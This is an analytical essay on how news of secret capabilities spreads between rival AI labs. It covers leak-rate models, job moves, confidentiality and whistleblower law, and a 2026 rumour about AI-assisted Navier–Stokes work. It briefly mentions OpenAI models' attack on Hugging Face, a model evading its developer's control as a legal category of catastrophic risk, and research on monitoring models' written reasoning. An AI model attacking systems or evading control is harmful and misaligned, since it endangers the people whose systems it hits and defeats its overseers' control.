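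An accident had given outsiders an earlier chance to learn about the weapons work. In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. By October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt had reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths. A few months later, it described an explosion at a military site that had released anthrax and killed about a thousand people. A CIA report from October 1979, based on an émigré's account, put the deaths at 40 to 60. The rumours were right about the city and the kind of building, and eventually about the disease. But the newspaper's lower figure was still about 15 times the confirmed death toll, and the anthrax had escaped because maintenance staff failed to replace a filter, not because of an explosion.

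People living nearby did not necessarily hear anything. An American physicist who spoke Russian was in Sverdlovsk on an exchange that spring and noticed nothing unusual.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He says in the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he thought the Soviet story was at least plausible. New cases had kept appearing for six weeks, even though a cloud of spores passes within hours and textbooks gave anthrax an incubation time of five to seven days. Contaminated meat stored in people's refrigerators could explain the later cases.

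Meselson tried to arrange a visit to Sverdlovsk through one Soviet contact after another. A senior official he met through the Pugwash conferences, which bring together scientists from rival countries, first encouraged a visit and then withdrew the offer. An aide to the Soviet health minister replied that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself, to save Meselson the trouble, and that there was nothing there. When Meselson was finally invited to Moscow, a general and a former health minister blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their case in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

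Meselson now says that he had no firm belief at the time, and that readers mistook his report of what the Soviets had told him for his own opinion. But his Senate testimony, as Wampler and Blanton describe it, went further than reporting the Soviet account, and it is probably a better guide to his views in 1989 than an interview given decades later. The outbreak lasted six weeks, which gave him a real scientific reason to doubt the American account. His contacts then brought him more and more support for the Soviet account, but all of it came from people who depended on the same official story.

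Some of them may have believed the lie. Meselson suspects that it began with the staff of the military site, who would not have wanted to tell Moscow that they had killed dozens of people. Boris Yeltsin, the regional Communist Party chief at the time, also thought that the KGB and the military had deceived him. So even an honest friend can pass on a lie. A researcher at an AI lab might repeat, in good faith, an innocent explanation that managers had given to the whole staff.

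Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the outbreak had come from a military accident. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June and again the following year. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. Meselson's wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, visited the victims' families and asked where each victim had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported that most victims had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily in that direction on only one day. Old experiments showed that inhaled spores could take weeks to make someone ill, which removed Meselson's original objection. The addresses and wind records could settle the question because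 Soviet officials could not change them to fit the story about the meat.

### Outsiders who found it for themselves

Nobody leaked the two cryptographic secrets in the table before outsiders found the same methods. Public-key encryption lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private another that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that such a system was possible, and in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to build one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976. In 1977 three MIT researchers found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

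Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looking for patterns in how the results differ. IBM's researchers knew the technique by 1974, when they were designing a cipher that became an American standard. The NSA already knew it and asked IBM to keep quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990 and noticed that the old cipher resisted it surprisingly well, which suggested that its designers had known about it. The standard was public, but only someone who knew the attack could recognise this evidence. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in 1994 that they had known.

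In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the atomic bomb set out to determine its technical details. They had spent the war on radar, so no secrecy agreement covered them. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, they gave a series of seminars, starting from the government's official account of the project and extrapolating wherever they could. By early 1946 they had compiled a book.

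Researchers who rediscover something learn that it can be done, but not who has already done it. Diffie and Hellman did not learn from their own success that GCHQ had got there first. Rediscovery also limits how useful a warning can be. If a rival will find the same capability in its own model in three months, a friend's tip can give it at most three months' notice.

### Grimes's leak rate

These cases are too few and too varied to give a rate. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist David Grimes (2016) tried to calculate, using the number of people who know a secret, how quickly it becomes public. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have been exposed long ago.

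Let N be the number of people who know a secret, and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. The chance that none of them does so in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year and assumes that they come at random moments. The chance L that the secret is public after t years is then

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

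where exp(x) means e to the power x. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes over time, but this version still holds for a constant group.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out. One was PRISM, the NSA's mass surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The others were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI crime laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to one half and solving for p gives the lowest value of p consistent with that assumption.

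| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million. With that figure, if 1,000 people at a lab knew about a dangerous model, the expected number of exposures in a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0041. The chance of public exposure within the year would be 1 − exp(−0.0041), or about 0.4%. Using the figure from the FBI case instead would raise that chance to about 20%, almost fifty times as high.

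The head counts are also doubtful. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes counted whole institutions instead of the people who could have known. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. If only 3,000 of them could have known, p would be ten times higher, and the chance for our 1,000 people would rise to about 4%. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to make his estimate of p as low as was reasonable.

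Hagen also objects that the cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly secret from other doctors, while Snowden had to take extraordinary risks. The philosopher M. Dentith, in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, used the same cases to object that the people who exposed these secrets had discovered other people's wrongdoing and were not conspirators themselves. Hagen thinks this goes a little too far, since all of them worked for the institutions concerned. For an AI lab, the relevant number would include everyone who might come across the test results, as well as those officially told about them.

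Selection bias is the hardest problem to fix. Grimes estimated p only from secrets that had come out, because nobody can list the ones that haven't. Suppose ten secrets the size of PRISM had existed for six years and only one had come out. The chance of exposure by then would be nearer 10% than 50%, and p would fall to about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of Grimes's figure. Grimes admits that his sample may make p too high, but he thinks his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than offset this, which is hard to check. A list of exposed secrets drawn up in 1996 would have left out GCHQ's encryption work, which had then been secret for 26 years.

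The model is also less helpful for small groups and short periods. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. For 20 people over ten years, Grimes's figure gives only a 0.08% chance of exposure. A warning may be needed in less than a month, but the formula never allows more than one expected exposure a year, so the chance of exposure within a month can't exceed 8%, even if a million people know.

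The main problem for early warning, though, is that Grimes's p is the chance that someone makes a secret public, whereas an informal warning needs only one person to tell a friend who can act on it. Hagen notes that we have no idea how many secrets people tell their friends, lovers and relatives, or how many of those go no further. Suppose each of the 1,000 people had a 2% chance per year of telling one friend outside the lab. About 20 friends would hear each year, and the chance that none did would be about 2 in a billion. The chance of public exposure could still be 0.4% if only about one in 5,000 of these conversations led to it. It could also be 0.4% if nobody ever told a friend and the only risk was a whistleblower going to the press. Grimes's figure fits both situations, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the truth.

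GCHQ's secret reached at least one outsider in this way. Diffie had heard a rumour that the British had invented public-key encryption first, and in 1982 he went to see Ellis and asked him about it. Ellis would say little, except that Diffie and his colleagues had done much more with it than GCHQ had. In Grimes's model, the secret would have counted as intact for another 15 years.

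## What connects researchers at rival AI labs, and what keeps them silent?

Diffie had to seek out Ellis to ask about GCHQ's secret, but a researcher at an AI lab who wonders what a rival has built can often message a former colleague there. The colleague may not answer, because contracts, employers and several laws discourage disclosure.

### Moves between labs

Many cross-lab friendships begin when someone changes jobs. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

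Researchers often follow their colleagues to new employers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers joined him soon afterwards. The AlphaFold2 paper names 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left DeepMind. If the other 16 are all still there, 208 pairs of co-authors (13 × 16) have one person inside DeepMind and one outside, though some of the 13 went to start-ups rather than rival labs.

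Figures from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, suggest how quickly such ties form. Two years after joining, 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, according to Fortune (2025). These ratios don't show how many people moved. News doesn't necessarily flow mainly towards Anthropic either, because someone who moved there from OpenAI can tell old friends about Anthropic's models as easily as they can ask about OpenAI's.

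Fast growth adds ties between labs. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year. At that rate, at least 60% of the staff (1 − 1/2.52) arrived within the past year. Many will still be in touch with people at their last employer, but newcomers may be among the last to join a lab's most secret projects.

Some labs began as groups of friends who left another lab. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Mira Murati also came from OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines. Her chief scientist, John Schulman, helped found OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic.

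### Why California's law matters

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California has treated nearly all such agreements as void since 1872, so a researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday.

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, and credited much of Silicon Valley's success to a culture in which engineers changed jobs often and talked freely with people at other firms. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson replied in 1999 that the law had made this culture possible, since Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested Gilson's explanation in 2006 and found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other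 states, but about as often as in clusters elsewhere in California. That supports Gilson, because the law applies throughout California, while Silicon Valley's culture presumably doesn't. But in other industries, Californians changed employers no more often than workers elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

DeepMind is based in London, where courts will enforce reasonable non-competes. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had non-competes lasting up to a year. After a year away, a researcher's knowledge of unreleased models is of little use as a warning.

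California law lets people move freely between employers, but they may not take secrets with them. A promise to keep an employer's information confidential still binds them after they leave.

### Houses, conferences and papers

Some ties are older than the labs. When the charity Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Shared houses are still a familiar part of the AI safety community around San Francisco, but there seems to be no survey of how many researchers at rival labs live together or are close friends. The best evidence is anecdotal and overrepresents well-known people.

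Conferences such as NeurIPS bring thousands of researchers together each year, but mostly create acquaintances. Writing a paper together probably builds more trust. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni started a cross-industry paper in 2025 on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. All three later worked at OpenAI. Korbak came from Anthropic, Wang from the British government's AI Security Institute and Balesni from Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models. After OpenAI dismissed them, they described these careers in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

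Publication connects researchers at rival labs less than it used to. By April 2025, DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The scientists Price described sent one another drafts, but a DeepMind researcher whose paper is under embargo may not be allowed to show even the finished version to friends elsewhere.

### What a shared signature shows

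The broadest public sign of shared concern is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. A list of signers saved by GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) on the day it appeared has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that the total later passed 1,300.

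The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. But in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi estimated from LinkedIn headcounts that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's had signed.

Two people who signed the statement may never have spoken. Two nonprofits helped organise it, as The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and anyone who worked at a lab could sign on a website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore fairly safe for OpenAI's staff. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. People who won't publicly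 sign a statement that their own chief scientist has signed seem unlikely to pass secret test results to a rival.

An earlier letter suggests that news may not travel through private ties even when it is less sensitive. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused, employees of the two companies published a joint letter. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They would have had less need to write this publicly if friends at the two companies had already been keeping each other well informed.

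### Where ties are thin

Chinese labs were absent from the statement's main groups of signers, unsurprisingly, since it was addressed to Washington. Researchers do sometimes move between American and Chinese labs. Shunyu Yao, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. But Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, had never left China to study or work. Few of them would have an old colleague in San Francisco, and anyone who did would risk a spying investigation by telling that colleague about a secret model. An informal warning between the two countries is therefore much less likely than one between two Californian labs.

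Ties can also be sparse within a single city. A lab could have hundreds of friendships with rivals' staff but none among the people who first see what a new model can do. Safety researchers are the most likely to have written papers with rivals' staff, but a small group training a model may see its capabilities before the safety researchers test it. Suppose 30% of a lab's employees have a close friend on a rival's safety team. If a project's 20 members were a random sample of employees, the chance that none of them had such a friend would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. But if the project draws on engineers of whom only 3% have one, the chance is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

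Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". That is probably true of risks that only appear in a safety test, but less likely to be true of a sudden jump in ability during training.

### Compartments and contracts

Labs limit who can talk about a project as well as who can see its results. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. An employee who has to do that at work will be reluctant to mention the project to a housemate who works at Anthropic.

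Employees also sign confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a June 2024 letter in which current and former employees of the two companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them voicing concerns outside their companies. They wanted anonymous ways to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, but did not ask for the right to tell competitors.

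### Dismissals

People can lose their jobs for breaking these rules. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*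 (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of whistleblowers, quotes Balesni as saying he heard that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputes their account. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

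The dismissals probably discourage informal warnings, whichever side is right. METR was working with OpenAI's permission, and the researchers say that senior managers supported Balesni's work with other companies. If people can lose their jobs over contacts they believed were authorised, someone thinking of telling a rival about a secret model can expect worse. Korbak and his co-authors write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is plausible, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

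OpenAI had allowed its staff to express alarm. In September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. Neither post revealed what a particular model could do. A researcher may therefore easily learn that a friend at another lab is pessimistic, but not be allowed to see the test score that would explain why.

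### Trade-secret suits

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The training method behind a dangerous model almost certainly qualifies, and the fact that the model has reached a milestone may qualify too. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee who reveals a trade secret without permission can be liable, and so can a recipient who has reason to know that the employee broke a duty to keep it. A careful listener may therefore stop a friend before the friend says anything useful. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, but they have to prove that the employee meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the owner would be harmed.

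Lawyers say that AI companies are turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property law protects AI poorly (Law360, *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Reuters, *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now*, 2026). In June she dismissed an amended version and did not let xAI amend it again. She reasoned that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

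That decision makes it safer for a lab to hire from its rivals. It does little to protect an employee who tells a friend a secret, because Lin judged OpenAI's conduct, not whether the employees had kept their promises.

In another case, which is still open, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026 over secrets about consumer devices. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says 400 people have left Apple to join it, and that Apple is trying to intimidate others who might leave. Apple denies the counterclaims, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Engineers who see former colleagues named in a lawsuit may become more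 careful about what they tell friends, even though this dispute isn't about dangerous models.

### When a tip becomes insider trading

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are publicly traded. News that one of them has a much stronger model could move its share price, and a friend who hears it might buy shares.

An employee who passes on such news can be liable for insider trading even without trading. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that the person who gave the tip is liable only if they broke a duty for personal benefit. The benefit can be money or a favour in return, and giving confidential information to a relative or friend who trades on it also counts. The Court confirmed the rule about gifts in *Salman v. United States* (2016), in which a banker had tipped off his brother, who passed the tips to a relative by marriage.

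*Dirks* also shows why a sincere warning is probably not insider trading. A former insurance executive told an analyst, Raymond Dirks, that his old company was committing fraud. Dirks investigated and told clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Court found no violation, because the insiders who spoke to Dirks wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally. Someone who reveals a milestone purely to prevent harm is in a similar position, especially if the listener doesn't trade. Their position is weaker if they expect useful news in return, and von Hippel's engineers nearly always expected a favour back.

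News about an unlisted lab can create the same problem. In 2024, a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee, liable for using confidential news about his own employer to trade in another company's shares. News that a private lab's model can break into well-defended systems could affect the share prices of security firms.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect only certain people, and only when they report certain subjects to certain recipients. The main laws for a lab employee in California or Europe are below, along with a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, which Congress does not appear to have passed.

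| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the information | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or another such employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's rules for developers |
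| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | A suspected breach of the law |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, from liability under trade-secret law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | For officials and lawyers, only a suspected breach of the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Federal officials, Congress, or a manager | AI security flaws, breaches of the law, and failures to respond to serious dangers |
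| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | A breach of the AI Act |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with biological weapons and a model evading its developer's control. A covered employee who reports a dangerous model is therefore protected even if the lab has broken no law. The protection covers a cyber tester whose job is to assess these risks, but probably not an engineer who sees the same result by chance. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting, and labs must report certain incidents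 to the state.

None of these laws clearly protects someone who tells a friend at a rival lab. Read literally, SB 53 comes closest, because the friend may also be an employee who assesses catastrophic risks. But the argument that it protects the disclosure fails because the friend has no authority to investigate or correct a problem at another company.

The trade-secret immunity allows disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so a researcher could perhaps argue that the friend was only carrying a message to the government. But the researcher would have to show that they told the friend in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A warning meant to help a rival check its own test environments wouldn't meet that condition. Reaching a dangerous capability is also often legal, so there may be no breach to report.

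The EU Whistleblower Directive covers only breaches of EU law, and it protects workers who go public about them if, for example, they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It could protect a worker who tells a newspaper that a lab has unlawfully ignored a dangerous model, but not one who tells only a friend at a competitor such as Anthropic, because a private message isn't public disclosure.

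A tester in California who wants legal protection should therefore go to the attorney general, and may talk to a lawyer first. The friend at the rival lab might be able to act sooner, but the tester has good legal reasons not to tell the friend.

### The case for keeping quiet

These barriers protect the public as well as the labs' profits. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, anyone who hears a warning that names the software learns where to look for the flaw. If each person who hears the warning tells three others, four rounds of retelling reach 120 people, any one of whom could misuse the information or post it online. In biology the danger can last longer, because a software maker can fix a flaw but nobody can withdraw a method for making a pathogen more contagious once it has spread.

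Even a vague warning can do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between dangerous data, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, and dangerous ideas, which can help someone merely by showing what is possible. A warning that a lab's model can design a working bioweapon contains no instructions, but it could encourage a malicious group to try the next model that becomes available. American physicists faced a similar problem in 1940. They withheld Fermi's measurement of carbon, which may have helped keep Germany from building a reactor.

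Confidentiality can also help people inside a lab speak up. Testers may write more frankly about a failure if they don't expect competitors to read about it. And if managers think staff are passing results to rivals, they are likely to show results to fewer people, and those left out may include someone who would have objected to a dangerous plan.

None of this justifies hiding a milestone from everyone. Government specialists can receive the details in confidence, and a rival's safety team often doesn't need them. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with people at other organisations. A tester who warns a friend could also leave out such details, but the friend would then have to trust the tester's account.

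## How has news of unreleased AI capabilities spread so far?

In September 2026, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a mathematics problem after its researchers heard a rumour that someone else had solved it first. People on both sides have since published accounts, so we can compare the rumour with what happened. Outsiders have also learned of unreleased AI capabilities from press reports about OpenAI's Q* project, files Anthropic left exposed online, and the Axios report of November 2026.

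### What the mathematicians had proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries the same prize. The Euler equations are simpler and describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Whether their solutions can blow up is also a famous question, but it has no prize. Each problem has a forced version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and an unforced one.

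Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on these questions for most of a year. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and built on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Buckmaster says the collaboration was personal and that neither employer took part. On 15 August the pair found that the forced Euler equations can blow up. By 22 August they had verified the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They believed they had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they hadn't solved Navier–Stokes itself. They wanted more time to make the proofs readable before publishing anything.

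### What people heard

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives 1 September as the date the company heard that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. This was 17 days after the pair's breakthrough. Nobody has publicly shown how the news first got out.

Buckmaster could partly trace one chain of sources. On 2 September, a colleague at the Courant Institute, his part of the university, emailed him about a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major open problem. The colleague had heard it from an analyst in the UK, who had heard it from someone else. The rumour had therefore passed through at least three people before it came back to Buckmaster, one of the two people who knew the truth.

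Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, also tried to trace the rumour. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from those days, reprints what he found. He first heard, third-hand from an OpenAI employee, that Anthropic had solved one prize problem. A different friend at OpenAI then told him it was two, but later said that their source had garbled the story. A mathematics professor told him the problem was the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven, not Navier–Stokes. Finally, Glazer learned that in the original version of the rumour, Claude had proved both conjectures true. For Navier–Stokes, that would mean flows always stay smooth, whereas the pair's work on Euler pointed towards blow-up.

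None of the OpenAI employees spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI. Glazer had heard it from more than one person there, but they may all have been repeating the same colleague.

The rumour then reached the public when Andrew Curran, who writes about AI for a large audience, posted a "prediction" that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes and that experts were reviewing the proof. The post got 3.4 million views, although according to Glazer, Curran had no independent information. Two coincidences made the rumour more believable. The mathematician Terence Tao had just published a detailed discussion of how an AI solution to Navier–Stokes might harm mathematics, and Anthropic had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Tao then said he knew of no significant progress on Navier–Stokes, and Glazer declared the rumour dead.

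Glazer was right about nearly every detail, but within days Buckmaster and Alpöge published a major result. A lab that had dismissed the rumour because its details were wrong would have missed a real advance.

Someone at Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough on a famous problem, as the rumour claimed, but most of the rumour's errors made the story more impressive. People said the problem was a Millennium Prize Problem, when it had no prize, and later that two such problems had been solved. They also credited Claude alone with work that two people had done using several companies' models. People may be more likely to repeat a story when it sounds more impressive.

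It is less clear whether people were wrong to call it Anthropic's result. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. He also says Alpöge's posts on X made the project look at least partly Anthropic's, as TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports.

### What OpenAI did about it

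OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August that was unusually good at mathematics. After hearing the rumour, the company used this model to run groups of AI agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI says the agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started. The first agents must therefore have started by the morning of 2 September, within about a day of the company hearing the rumour.

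On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI, saying that the rumour might be about him, that people were confused about which problem it concerned, and that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in. He didn't say which problem they had solved. The mathematician replied the same day that details would help "to avoid competing", and offered computing power. Buckmaster put off a call until the following week.

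His caution is understandable, because naming the problem would have told a much richer competitor where to look. But the email only partly corrected the rumour. It confirmed that there was a real result, and OpenAI could still believe that the result was Navier–Stokes.

Meanwhile, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. This persuaded the company that Navier–Stokes was its best prospect, so it moved agents there from the other problems. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

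On 6 September OpenAI contacted the pair to propose a joint announcement, still believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It learned only then that they had solved forced Euler instead. The company had completed the whole project under this false impression, even though people on the two sides had been in touch for days.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) across all the problems. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that these would cost $15 million at the public price of Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price.

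The pair published just before midnight on 7 September, sooner than they had wanted, and Buckmaster apologised for the paper, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI announced its own proof the next day, five days after releasing GPT‑6 Astra, and disclosed that it had a model "significantly more capable" than Astra. The disclosure was accurate, although an inaccurate rumour about Anthropic's capabilities had led to it.

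Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for an attacker to set AI agents looking for it. Similarly, a rival that hears that a model has a dangerous capability may test whether its own model has it too, and might put far more computing power into the attempt than it otherwise would.

### Where the accounts differ

Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour, but they disagree about whether it had any other information. Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their Codex sessions. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look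 up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before they published it. But it says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data. Alpöge gave the company credit for admitting the possibility.

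The method is also in dispute. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else attacking the problem that way. OpenAI replies that it gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow such a force. It adds that its Euler result is a different theorem from the pair's and that the proofs differ significantly. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

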